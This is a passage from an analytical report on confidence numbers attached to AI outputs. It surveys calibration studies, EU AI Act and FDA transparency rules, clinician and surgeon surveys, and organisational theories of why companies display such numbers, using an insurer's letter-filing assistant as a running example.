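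Two studies from the autumn of 2026 show that how well confidence numbers track correct answers depends heavily on the task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single anonymous text and asked for the author's name and a confidence between 0 and 1. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stated 0.25 or more, it named the right person 87% of the time. On one of the test sets, anonymous peer reviews for a machine learning conference, it was right on 55% of the texts overall. A cut-off at 0.25 is thus useful for picking out fairly reliable attributions, even though a confidence of 0.25, taken literally, means a one-in-four chance of being right.

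The same researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 only an author's name and asked how familiar the model was with that person. These ratings, which the model made without seeing the text, predicted very well whether it would later identify the writer. It identified the writer of 92% of the stories by authors it had rated as well known to it, and of fewer than 2% of the texts by people it had rated as unknown.

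*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) also asked frontier models about the author of a text, but about age instead of name. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the guess was right or higher when the guess was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the number was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right.

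A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can detect whether its training data included a writer's work, but has no comparable sign that it has misjudged someone's age. This explanation also fits much of the other evidence. Confidence numbers from large models tend to be informative when the questions range from familiar to impossible, and less so when the questions are all of one kind and the errors come from misreading or misjudgment. Numbers from small models are often uninformative even when the questions vary that widely.

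An insurer's mail is mostly of the second kind. The letters are similar, the assistant files most of them correctly, and the mistakes come from odd cases that look ordinary. A good score on a varied public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the 0.92 confidence score will help a clerk find the mistakes.

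## What laws, regulators and users ask for

The main public rules on AI transparency call for figures, but mostly for aggregate accuracy, which the maker measures before anyone uses the system. People who work with AI output come closer to asking for a confidence number beside each answer, at least in medicine, where researchers have interviewed and surveyed them.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and setting the price of a person's life insurance. Annex I lists product-safety laws, which extends the high-risk category to AI in products like medical devices. An assistant that files letters about burst pipes would probably fall outside both lists.

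The European Commission's *Article 13*, a consolidated text from July 2026, covers what the company that develops a system or puts it on the market (the provider) must tell the organization that uses it (the deployer). It requires instructions for use that state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics". This is the level referred to in Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, that testing has validated and that the deployer can expect. The instructions must also name known circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

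If the insurer's assistant did fall under the Act, its instructions might state that it chose the right label for 92% of 1,000 typed letters and 71% of 200 handwritten ones. This information could fit on one page of a manual, and the clerk's screen would not need to show a number.

Article 13 also requires the instructions, where applicable, to describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, and to help deployers interpret that output. These requirements don't mention confidence numbers, but a provider could offer one for this purpose, or could highlight the sentence in the policyholder's letter that led to the label.

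Article 13 may matter more once a provider decides to show a number. It requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A provider that displays 0.92 would presumably have to explain what that number is a probability of, and a definition such as "how reliable the recommendation is" would be hard to defend.

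The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as something to take into account, and a confidence number could be one of those tools. But it doesn't require one, and a high number might increase automation bias.

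The article's most specific safeguard, which also doesn't use a score, covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Deployers may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Legislators could have set a minimum score instead, since such software typically computes how similar two faces are. EU or national law may exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers double verification disproportionate.

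After the changes made in 2026, these duties will start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to the annotated edition of *Article 13*.

### What the FDA means by "confidence"

Medical regulators use the word "confidence" more freely than the AI Act does, but they usually mean a confidence interval, which is a range around a measured figure. If the insurer's assistant files a share *p* of *n* test letters correctly, a common approximation for the 95% interval is:

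$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 920 correct out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 90.3% to 93.7%. If the insurer tested 100,000 letters and got the same 92%, the interval would narrow to about 91.8% to 92.2%. The larger test only makes the estimate of overall accuracy more precise.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) is for companies that want to market medical devices containing AI. It recommends, but doesn't require, that a device's label report performance metrics, all with confidence intervals, and explain how performance differs between important groups of patients.

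One recommendation looks like a request for confidence numbers. The public summary should include "a description of the statistical confidence level of predictions" and, where they apply, other measures of uncertainty. In statistics, a confidence level is normally the 95% in "95% confidence interval". On that reading, this is another request about tested performance. But "of predictions" could also mean that each prediction needs its own figure.

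The draft contains a worked example that favors the first reading. An imaginary program reads a ten-second heart recording and screens for "Disease X". It displays one of three messages: the disease is present and the patient needs further evaluation, the disease is unlikely, or the recording is too poor to use. No patient gets a number. The sample public summary reports a test on 25,000 patients instead:

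| Message | Patients | Message correct | Share correct (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease X present | 7,600 | 4,200 | 55.3% (54.1% to 56.4%) |
| Disease X unlikely | 17,400 | 16,600 | 95.4% (95.1% to 95.7%) |

The manufacturer could use the last column as confidence numbers, printing "55%" beside every positive message and "95%" beside every negative one. These figures would be calibrated on the test data by construction, and they would discriminate fairly well between correct and wrong messages, with an AUROC of 0.80 on the counts in the table. But every patient with the same message would get the same figure, so a doctor who already knew the two percentages would learn nothing from seeing them.

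They would also be valid only for similar patients. In the example, 20% of patients have the disease. At a clinic where only 5% have it, a positive message would be correct about 21% of the time if the program detected the disease equally well.

The draft says more about numbers for individual patients when a device already produces them. For a device that outputs a continuous risk score, it lists calibration plots among the suitable evaluation methods. It asks manufacturers to explain any calibration of the model's output and, on the label, any extra metrics that add context to a result. It also warns that explanatory tools and visualizations could "significantly mislead users" unless the manufacturer designs them well and validates them for their intended users. Under this approach, a manufacturer can omit a confidence number but should have evidence for any it includes.

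The guidance was still a draft in February 2026, when the FDA had it on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, the lower of two priority levels. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was again among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, so the document was probably still a draft then. Rules for devices built on generative AI, which includes language models, are at an earlier stage. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

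### The joint transparency principles

These regulators come closest to asking for a figure with each output in *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), a set of principles that the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, wrote with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, it is good practice to communicate a device's limitations, which can include "confidence intervals associated with the provided outputs".

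How a manufacturer could follow this advice depends on what the device produces. The examples in this table are invented:

| Figure | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Interval around tested performance | "Detects 84% of cases (82.9% to 85%)" | The device's record over many patients |
| Interval around one output | "The heart pumps out 55% of its blood per beat (50% to 60%)" | One measurement of one patient |
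| Confidence number | "Disease X, 92% confident" | The chance that one answer is correct |

A device that measures something can show a range around its result. A label such as "Disease X" or "water damage" has no such range, so a designer who wanted to show uncertainty would probably add a confidence number. The principles don't call for one, though. They list confidence intervals alongside known failure modes and patient groups missing from the data, all of which could go in a manual. The principles are also only considerations for good practice and impose no duty.

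### Buying a language model

A memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, tells federal agencies what to require from vendors when they buy language models. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the models must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A model could do this in words, for example by writing that two sources give different dates.

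Agencies must also request documents about the model, including its benchmark scores, and they may ask for further evaluations of its accuracy or honesty. These scores are also averages over many test questions. The summary lists no requirement for a score with each answer.

Private buyers can ask for confidence scores even where no law requires them. Microsoft, ServiceNow and LandingAI already offer scores for individual fields or recommendations, so a customer can write "shows a confidence score" into a contract and expect several vendors to qualify. But LandingAI's ranking score would meet that requirement, and so would a score that is always 0.90. To get a useful score, the buyer would have to specify the event it refers to, the test cases and the minimum discrimination.

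### What clinicians and surgeons request

The phrase "shades of confidence" comes from a doctor in an Australian intensive care unit. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's condition will trigger the hospital's early-warning system. The tool is an algorithm trained on medical records, not a language model. The doctor wanted "not just a score but some idea of how confident the system is", perhaps with confidence intervals.

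The tool already produced a risk score, so the doctor was asking how far to trust a number already on the screen. That is closer to the second row of the table above than to the third. Six of the 14 participants said that such a tool should communicate its certainty or its potential for bias. Nine said that evidence that the tool works would affect their trust, and one of them wanted to see it outperform clinicians in their own type of hospital. In this small group, tested performance therefore came up at least as often as a measure of certainty.

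Interviews in the Netherlands suggest that the people who build these systems may be more interested in showing uncertainty than the people who use them. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues spoke to eight clinicians and eight AI experts about decision-support tools in general. The experts wanted clinicians to see an uncertainty band, which would show when the model was handling an unusual case. The clinicians wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data, and when a result was "good enough" to base a treatment on. One clinician said they could work out what a performance metric meant but not whether the value was good.

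Surgeons gave the clearest support for a percentage. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons, mostly from the UK and the US, about software that outlines anatomical structures in video of pituitary surgery. The software uses computer vision, again not a language model. Each surgeon saw the same still image five times, each time with a different addition, and rated each version on several statements, including that it showed how accurate the AI's prediction was.

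| Addition to the image | What it displays | Average rating | Rating for showing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | Colors for how certain the software is at each point | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Certainty score | One percentage for each structure | 4.08 | 4.38 |
| Scene similarity score | A percentage for how closely the scene matches the training images | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Nearest neighbors | Two similar training images | 3.68 | 3.64 |
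| Saliency map | Colors for the regions that mattered most to the software | 3.62 | 3.53 |

The surgeons also ranked the five additions against the plain outlines. They placed both certainty displays clearly above the outlines alone, but not the saliency map or the similar images.

The certainty score was rated 4.38 for showing accuracy, the highest rating any display received on any statement. The researchers wanted opinions on the idea of each display, so they made up plausible percentages and drew them onto the image with presentation software. The surgeons therefore couldn't have known whether the score tracked accuracy. Their ratings are good evidence that a percentage looks like a measure of accuracy to experienced professionals. The similarity score got 4.11 on the same statement, although it measures how familiar the scene is and doesn't directly measure whether an outline is in the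 right place.

The surgeons were more skeptical in their written comments. The pituitary gland lies close to the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, and one surgeon asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Even if the percentage is perfectly calibrated, the answer also depends on how bad hitting the artery would be and whether the surgeon can check its position another way, for example with ultrasound.

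Another surgeon worried about anchoring, where other numbers on the screen affect how a score looks. An 80 might seem acceptable beside scores in the 60s and unacceptable beside scores in the 90s. Others objected that one percentage for a whole structure doesn't show which part is uncertain. Because the score is an average, high confidence at the center can hide low confidence at the edge, where the surgeon is about to drill. Similarly, the single 0.92 for a summary with four statements doesn't show which statements are uncertain.

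The participants in all three studies were volunteers who reported their preferences. None of the studies tested language models, so they are weak evidence of what an insurance clerk or a lawyer wants from a chatbot's answer. The surgeons' question would apply there too, because a clerk who sees 0.75 also has to decide whether that is high enough to send the letter on.

### From a tested figure to a number on the screen

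A rule about tested performance could still lead a company to put a confidence number beside every answer. The steps that follow are an inference, because none of these rules or studies documents a company taking them.

Suppose again that the AI Act covers the insurer's assistant. The provider tests it on 1,000 letters and writes "92% accurate" in the instructions, as Article 13 requires. Clerks seldom open the instructions, so the product team moves the figure to the screen, where it appears beside each letter like a confidence number. Then a customer complains that the figure never changes. The team replaces it with verbalized confidence, which is the easiest changing number to add. The screen looks much the same as before, although nobody has tested the new number.

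The middle step, moving information from the manual to the screen, has some support. The FDA's draft advises manufacturers to give users information when they need it, and lists displays, reports and alerts among the places to put it. The joint principles recommend using the software's interface well. The participants in the Dutch interviews also preferred information about a model to be inside the software, and several clinicians doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read about it elsewhere.

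The team could instead have counted how often each label was right in the test and shown that figure, as in the Disease X example. The "water damage" label might be right 96% of the time and "accommodation costs" 78% of the time. The figure would vary from letter to letter and would rest entirely on tested performance. But it would be the same for any two letters with the same label. The main attraction of a number that the model writes itself is that it can differ between such letters.

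But these rules can't explain most of the confidence numbers in use today. The relevant duties in the AI Act don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, the FDA's text is a nonbinding draft, and many of the products that show scores do routine office work that neither covers. Some companies may be preparing for the rules early, but the rest have chosen to show numbers the rules don't require.

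## Why organizations want a number they have reason to doubt

During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow was a weather officer in the US Army Air Forces. Some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead. The unit's statisticians found these forecasts no better than chance, and the forecasters agreed and asked to stop. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (Saltelli, 2017) quotes the reply as Arrow remembered it: the commanding general "is well aware that the forecasts are no good", but he needs them "for planning purposes".

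The general was in much the same position as a company that shows confidence numbers even though no rule requires them, except that he knew his numbers had failed a test.

### The general's forecasts

Arrow himself is the best source for the story, which he told in *Eminent Economists*, a 1992 essay collection. *Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (Syll, 2014) reprints a longer passage, in which Arrow says the reply "read approximately like this". He was giving the gist of a letter from almost fifty years earlier.

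An encyclopedia entry, *Arrow, Kenneth Joseph (born 1921)*, gives a slightly different account. The group had to predict the number of rainy days in combat areas, and the statisticians compared its methods with a simple rule based on historical data. Junior officers then wrote to the general suggesting that he disband the group, whereas in Arrow's version the forecasters themselves asked to stop. The general's secretary answered six months later, and the group stayed.

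*Kenneth J. Arrow* (1986), a chapter in a volume of essays in his honor, mentions the test against historical averages. In *Early Life*, a summary of an oral-history interview, Arrow recalls that he checked forecasts but never made them, and that he was reprimanded for ignoring the chain of command. The summary doesn't connect the reprimand with the forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Kenneth Arrow, weather officer* quotes a history of economics that dates his commission to September 1943, so the exchange probably took place between then and his discharge in 1946. None of these accounts names the general or reproduces the letter. The test is fairly well documented, but the general's reply seems to come from memory.

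Did the general have a good reason? A planner does need some figure for rainy days, or the people who schedule flights and the people who order fuel will each assume something different. But a forecast with no skill is a poor choice. Suppose an area has ten rainy days in an average month, with a standard deviation of three. A planner who always assumes ten has a mean squared error of 3² = 9. Now suppose the forecasts *F* vary as much as the actual number of rainy days *W* and have the same average, but are unrelated to it:

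$$E\left[(F-W)^2\right] = \text{Var}(F) + \text{Var}(W) = 9 + 9 = 18$$

The historical average would have served the planner better and needed no forecasting group. So the need for a planning figure explains why the general wanted a number, but not why he wanted the group's forecast.

Perhaps making the forecast was useful in itself. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study in which only 14% of technology forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded. It also cites Rowe and Wright's suggestion that the consensus people reach while making a forecast may be worth more than the forecast's accuracy. Officers who argue about next month's rain may at least end up with the same plan. A language model can produce a confidence number without anyone meeting or arguing, so that benefit is missing.

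Another possibility is that the plan had a space for a forecast and someone had to fill it. Saltelli quotes a book on environmental models about a discredited rule for predicting how much shoreline a rise in sea level will erode. The rule remains in wide use because nobody claims to have another model that predicts this. Business software can create the same need. If the insurer's case system was built for an older document reader that supplied a confidence number, its database has a column for one. When a language model replaces the old reader, filling the column is easier than redesigning the system. Some confidence numbers may survive this way even if nobody believes in them, though this is a guess.

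To compare the explanations, suppose the insurer's clerks check 1,000 letters and find that the confidence number has an AUROC of 0.51, so it is practically uninformative. The insurer's next step depends on why it wanted the number. If it only needed an agreed figure for planning, it should replace the number with the assistant's overall accuracy, much as the general could have used the historical average.

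### Asking for information as a sign of competence

Martha Feldman and James March argued in 1981 that organizations gather far more information than they use, and that this is often reasonable. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, a blog post about their paper, quotes their description of people in organizations: "They ask for reports and do not read them." Some also make decisions before the information they requested arrives.

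Several of the mechanisms they describe apply to confidence numbers. One is that the people who gather information are usually not the people who use it. At the insurer, a product team can add verbalized confidence with one more line in the prompt, but the clerks have to read the number for every letter. The team has no reason to ask whether each number is useful enough to display.

Managers also know that others will judge their decisions once the outcome is clear. Since they can't know which fact will turn out to matter, they collect as many as they can. A manager who approves the assistant may therefore want confidence numbers in the records without planning to look at them. Organizations also collect information to monitor their work, and most of it stays unused unless something goes wrong.

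Feldman and March mainly argue that information serves as a symbol of good decision-making. People expect a good decision-maker to gather evidence and weigh it. When they can't easily tell how good a decision is, they judge it by the evidence they can see. A manager who presents a chart of a new assistant's confidence numbers looks more careful than one who says the assistant seems to work well, even if nobody in the room could say what event the numbers refer to.

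An advantage of this explanation of confidence numbers is that it doesn't require anyone to be fooled about the model, but it is hard to test. Reports would go unread if information were symbolic, but also if people were overloaded or had asked for the wrong thing. Eight to Late lists both overload and asking for the wrong thing among the ordinary causes.

If the insurer wants the number in order to look competent, it will keep the number after the failed test as long as few people know the result. It won't want to repeat the test or circulate the findings. Once customers and senior managers know that the number is uninformative, displaying it starts to look careless, and an insurer that wants to look competent has a reason to remove it.

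### Doing what proper organizations do

For Feldman and March, the signal comes mostly from people who want to look like good decision-makers. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan wrote about how whole organizations come to look alike. They argued that a society has widely shared rules about how an organization should work, some of them laws and others so familiar that people take them for granted. An organization that follows these rules gains legitimacy, meaning that customers, funders and officials accept it as a proper organization, whether or not following them improves its work.

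Following such rules can conflict with getting the work done. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations often respond by maintaining the formal practice, letting staff work in whatever way is effective, and avoiding close inspection of the difference. At the insurer, each letter would carry a confidence number, the policy document would mention it, and the clerks would file letters as they did before.

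Responsible use of AI now includes formal practices such as risk assessments, human review and some expression of uncertainty. A confidence number is an easy way to express uncertainty. Customers can also easily see it in a product demonstration, which is not true of a well-designed test. Once several vendors display a number, a vendor without one has to explain the omission to every customer, even if it left the number out because the number failed a test.

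This explanation and Feldman and March's predict different behavior when other companies change their practice. An insurer that wants to look legitimate will keep an uninformative number as long as comparable insurers show one, and drop it when they drop theirs. If publishing calibration tests became normal, the insurer would publish one too. A manager who uses the number to look analytical has less reason to copy other companies, and might even gain from being the only one who shows a number.

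### Protection against outside challenge

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to quantification out of weakness, when outsiders can challenge their judgment. Officials whom everyone trusts can rely on experience, but those who face suspicious legislators, rival agencies or angry citizens need a method that appears to leave no room for personal preference. One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose cost-benefit calculations became more formal as railroads, power companies and other agencies fought its dams and flood works.

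Saltelli draws on a similar idea from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described how officials use scientific knowledge to make decisions look objective. The decisions then appear to follow from a process anyone could verify rather than from one expert's whim.

Many people could challenge the insurer's decisions. A policyholder might ask why her hotel claim took three weeks, and an auditor might ask why clerks checked some letters and not others. "The score was above our limit" is easier to defend than "it looked fine to me". If Porter is right, confidence numbers should also be more popular in public bodies, hospitals and insurance companies than in small firms whose owners answer to nobody. None of the works discussed here makes that comparison.

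*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) points out that a decision-maker may want to push responsibility onto the forecaster, and that a probability or a range makes this harder than a single number does. If the assistant shows only "water damage" and is wrong, the clerk can blame the assistant. If it shows "water damage, 0.70", the clerk has had a warning and must explain why they didn't read the letter.

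A confidence score of 0.98 gives the clerk much less warning than a lower score would. It still looks like the product of a method, and it leaves the clerk with little to explain if the answer turns out to be wrong. An organization that wants protection from blame therefore has some reason to like scores that cluster near the top of the scale, and little reason to correct them. How courts and regulators actually assign blame after an error is a separate question.

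After the failed test, a challenger who obtains the results can show that this kind of insurer relied on a number it knew was uninformative. The insurer should therefore fix the number and document a new test, or remove the number. The same motive gave the insurer a reason not to run the test in the first place. This is why the defensive explanation fits Arrow's general badly, since a commander who feared an inquiry is unlikely to have confirmed in writing that the forecasts were no good.

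### Speakers prefer words, listeners prefer numbers

Individual readers may also want a number because it is clearer than a word. People tend to prefer words when they express a probability but numbers when they receive one, which *Verbal versus numerical probabilities* (Erev and Cohen, 1990) called a "preference paradox".

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, review several reasons why speakers choose words over numbers to express probabilities. Words take less effort, speakers doubt that their audience can handle numbers, and a vague word is harder to prove wrong. In one study they cite, even the US National Weather Service used words for 99.9% of the probability forecasts in its tweets.

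Their own experiment suggests that listeners have good reason to want numbers. The 1,202 participants first saw NATO's scale for expressing probability, on which "likely" means 60% to 90%. (Some saw only the words, without the percentages.) They then read an imaginary intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians, which gave its forecast as a word, a range of percentages, or both, and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. Participants whose forecast included percentages came closer to the scale on all three measures. Adding the word to the percentages did not improve their estimates further.

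The experiment measures whether readers understand what the analyst means, not whether the analyst is right. A clerk can likewise understand "0.92" perfectly and get no help from it.

Later research complicates the paradox. Juanchich and Sirota (2020), in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, argue that the methods of earlier studies differed too much to show clearly whether speakers prefer words or numbers. In their three experiments, people chose words more often overall. They mostly used words when the uncertainty came from their own lack of knowledge, and numbers when it came from a distribution of outcomes, as with repeated draws from a box. This difference became much smaller when the researchers held the precision of the uncertainty constant, which suggests that people choose words largely because what they know is vague.

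This challenge concerns speakers, so it doesn't cast doubt on listeners' preference for numbers. But it suggests that readers who get the number they prefer lose the sign of vagueness that a human speaker would have given. A clerk unsure about an odd letter would probably say "I think it's water damage", because the doubt is vague. The software requires the model to express its own doubt about the same letter as a whole number from 0 to 100.

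Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that whether numbers also make a speaker more credible depends on the forecast and on what happens afterward. In their first experiment, 258 people imagined consulting a financial advisor about a stock. The advisor gave the chance of a large rise as a word or a number, and participants learned the outcome before they rated the advisor.

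| Advisor's forecast of a large rise | Outcome | More credible advisor |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" or "about a 20% chance" | The stock rose | The one who used the number |
| "Unlikely" or "about a 20% chance" | The stock fell | The one who used the word |
| "Likely" or "about a 70% chance" | Either | No clear difference |

According to the researchers, "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility of a rise. An advisor who says "unlikely" therefore gets more credit when the stock falls, and more blame when it rises, than one who says "a 20% chance". "Likely" and "70%" both sound like advice to buy, so the choice between them makes no difference. Collins and Mandel also note that in earlier experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, the format made no significant difference until participants knew the outcome.

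Most AI answers come with a high number, so they belong in the last row of the table. On this evidence, a vendor gains little credibility by replacing "likely" with "92%". But the participants were judging a fictional human advisor, and 70% is well below the 98% or 100% that many models output. The experiment also didn't test whether people are impressed by a percentage because it looks like a measurement, as the surgeons may have been.

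Someone who wants numbers because they are clear has no reason to keep one that is clear but uninformative. They would want the insurer to fix it or replace it with a figure whose meaning is known, such as how often the "water damage" label was right in testing. They would be disappointed if the insurer removed the number without replacing it, even though they would lose no information.

### When people want to persuade, they avoid numbers

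Asking for a number may also be a sensible precaution against exaggeration. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) tested whether experts choose between numbers and words strategically.

The first study had 500 senders and 500 receivers from the general public. The sender knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, and the receiver had to predict that chance from the sender's message. Some senders earned more when the prediction was accurate, others when it was high, and others when it was low. The main group of senders prepared one message with a percentage and one with a word from a list of 13, such as "probable", and then said which they would rather send. In the second study, academic researchers described the size of an effect from a research paper to government policymakers.

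| | General public | Researchers and policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who chose words when rewarded for accuracy | 14% | 13% |
| Increase when rewarded for persuading | 25 points | 29 points |
| Numeric messages with little or no exaggeration despite that reward | 76% | 75% |

In the third row, "little" means at most 3 percentage points in the first study and 10% of the true effect in the second.

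The researchers think senders shifted to words because they were reluctant to lie. If the true chance is 57%, writing "66%" is false, while "it is probable" could be true and may persuade the receiver just as well. To check that imprecision was the cause, the researchers had another group of senders choose between an exact percentage and a range ten points wide. A range such as "between 55 and 65 percent" includes 57% but is centered above it. An incentive to persuade made these senders 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range.

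Persuasion also worked. Receivers paired with senders who wanted a high prediction gave predictions 22.7 points higher than those paired with senders who wanted a low one. Even receivers who knew their sender's incentive didn't correct for it enough.

An organization that asks its consultants for a percentage has learned that most people exaggerate less when they have to commit to a figure, and that anyone who refuses to give one may have something to hide. It would be natural to treat a language model the same way and regard its "92%" as more of a commitment than "very likely".

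But this reasoning applies poorly to language models. The senders who preferred numbers chose them, whereas a model writes a percentage because the prompt demands one. The deterrent was also people's discomfort at stating a falsehood, and there is no good reason to assume that a model writing "98" faces anything similar. Small open models were badly overconfident even though they had to give a figure. Some frontier models do state useful numbers, but this has to be established by testing them, because the numerical format is not evidence that a number is useful.

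The vendor is a more plausible counterpart to the human sender, since it employs people and wants to sell. But nobody at the vendor has to state the 0.92. Its staff choose a prompt or a formula and the software displays the result, so they can show a customer a screen full of high numbers without lying. If the documentation doesn't define the event whose probability is being given, the number is also as hard to disprove as the word "probable".

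Training might also teach models to sound persuasive, and some might learn to avoid numbers when they have the choice. Thaler and colleagues' experiments can't show whether this happens, because all their senders were people.

If the insurer asked for the number to guard against exaggeration, it should stop relying on the model's figure after the failed test and ask the vendor for its own figure. A sales manager who has to write "at least 90% of labels will be correct" into a contract is in the same position as the senders in the experiment, and can also lose money by exaggerating.

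### What a working number is good for

Wanting a number can still be rational. A percentage works better than words for some practical purposes, and it remains useful for some of these even if it is uninformative.

The most obvious reason is to rank cases. If 600 letters are all marked "fairly sure", a clerk can't tell which to open first. An uninformative number doesn't help either, so the insurer should fix it, or drop it and choose letters at random. Random checks would at least give a fair estimate of how many letters the assistant misfiles.

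Managers also want to compare products, but confidence numbers are less useful for this than they look, even when they are informative. A product that averages 0.97 isn't necessarily better than one that averages 0.88, because it may just be more overconfident. Claude Haiku 3, for example, stated much higher confidence than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the LifeEval questions, although its guesses were no better. To compare two products fairly, the insurer has to run both on the same letters and score the results.

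A number also lets an organization give many staff the same rule. Forty clerks told to check every label rated less than "likely" will apply the rule differently, because people interpret the word differently even after seeing an official scale. They can all apply "check everything below 0.85" in the same way. If the number is uninformative, they will still treat identical letters the same way, but it won't direct them to the letters that need checking. Checking every fifth letter would be just as consistent and much easier to explain.

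To treat the number as a probability rather than just a ranking, the insurer would also have to know what a misfiled letter costs. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* concludes that formal decision theory matters in only a limited range of applications, particularly where users know their own losses. Many organizations that ask for a probability have never worked out what an error costs them.

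The best practical argument for numbers is that people can check them later. Suppose the clerks look up 100 letters marked 0.92 and find that 80 have the right label. If the number were calibrated, they would expect about 92, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.92 \times 0.08} \approx 2.7$$

A result of 80 is more than four standard deviations below the expected 92, so the 0.92 was wrong. The same result is consistent with "likely" on the NATO scale and with almost any reading of "fairly sure". In this sense a false number is more useful than a vague word, because checking a hundred letters is enough to show that it is false.

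This benefit depends on someone recording the right answers. If the insurer stores confidence numbers for years but never the clerks' corrected labels, it can't be keeping the numbers to check them. If it stores both and a test shows that the numbers are uninformative, it should still record them for a while to see whether a new model or prompt improves them. Clerks don't need to see them in the meantime.

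Some evidence suggests that organizations seek information where they can use it. Daft and Lengel (1986) cite several studies in which units with more varied tasks processed more information, and others that link information processing to how uncertain the task is. If organizations requested information purely for show, it would be harder to explain why their requests follow the difficulty of the work. But these studies measured the amount or kind of information people handled, not how much it helped them.

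### Telling the motives apart

An insurer that wants to look competent and one that wants to sort letters may buy the same product and give the same reason. What insurers decide to do with the number after the failed test helps distinguish some of the motives, and how they respond to an offer of a replacement distinguishes more. Suppose the vendor proposes to remove the number and put a yellow flag on the letters most likely to be misfiled, and tests show that the flag finds most of the errors.

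| Why the insurer wants the number | What it does after the failed test | How it responds to the yellow flag |
|---|---|---|
| To look competent | Keeps the number and says little about the test | Declines, because a flag looks less like analysis |
| To look like other insurers | Keeps it until they drop theirs | Accepts if other insurers use flags |
| To defend its decisions | Fixes the number or removes it | Accepts if the tests come with it |
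| To tell readers clearly how sure the assistant is | Fixes it or shows a tested average | Accepts reluctantly, because a flag gives no degree of certainty |
| To find misfiled letters | Fixes it or drops it | Accepts at once |
| To have an agreed figure for planning | Replaces it with aggregate accuracy | Accepts, but still asks for an average |

These are predictions from the explanations, not observations. Real organizations will have several motives at once, and those motives can change. *Mingling Decision Making Metaphors* (Meyer, 1984), a study of how organizations decide on large investments, describes shifts from practical to symbolic action. The purpose of a confidence number could shift in the same way. A product team might add the number to sort letters, then keep it after a bad test because it is already in the sales brochure.

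Most of the evidence comes from far outside the market for language models. Feldman and March, Meyer and Rowan, and Porter wrote about organizations that had no language models, and the speakers in the experiments on words and numbers were people. The clinicians and surgeons who wanted some measure of certainty were users, not buyers. None of these researchers asked a company why it wanted confidence numbers from a language model, or tracked what the company did when the numbers turned out to be uninformative. The organizational explanations are plausible because they fit many other kinds of information, but that also makes it hard to say how much each contributes here.

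As an experiment, a vendor could tell a random half of its customers that the confidence number had failed a test, offer every customer the yellow flag, and count how many in each half still asked to keep the number.

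## What people do when an AI answer carries a confidence number

A clerk who sees a label with a confidence number of 0.92 has to accept or overrule the label, whatever the insurer's reason for showing the number. The surgeons who rated a certainty score highly never had to act on one, so their ratings don't show how a score would affect their decisions.

Psychologists studied how people rely on automated aids long before language models existed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform simulated flight tasks, some with instruments only and some with an added automated aid that was usually right. They counted how often students missed an event the aid hadn't flagged, and how often they followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Students with the aid missed more of the unflagged events than students with only the instruments.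 In *Humans and Automation* (1997), an earlier review of the wider field, Parasuraman and Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting automation that would have helped "disuse".

In principle, a confidence number lets a clerk rely on an AI assistant when the number is high and on their own judgment when it is low.

### Using the number without deciding better

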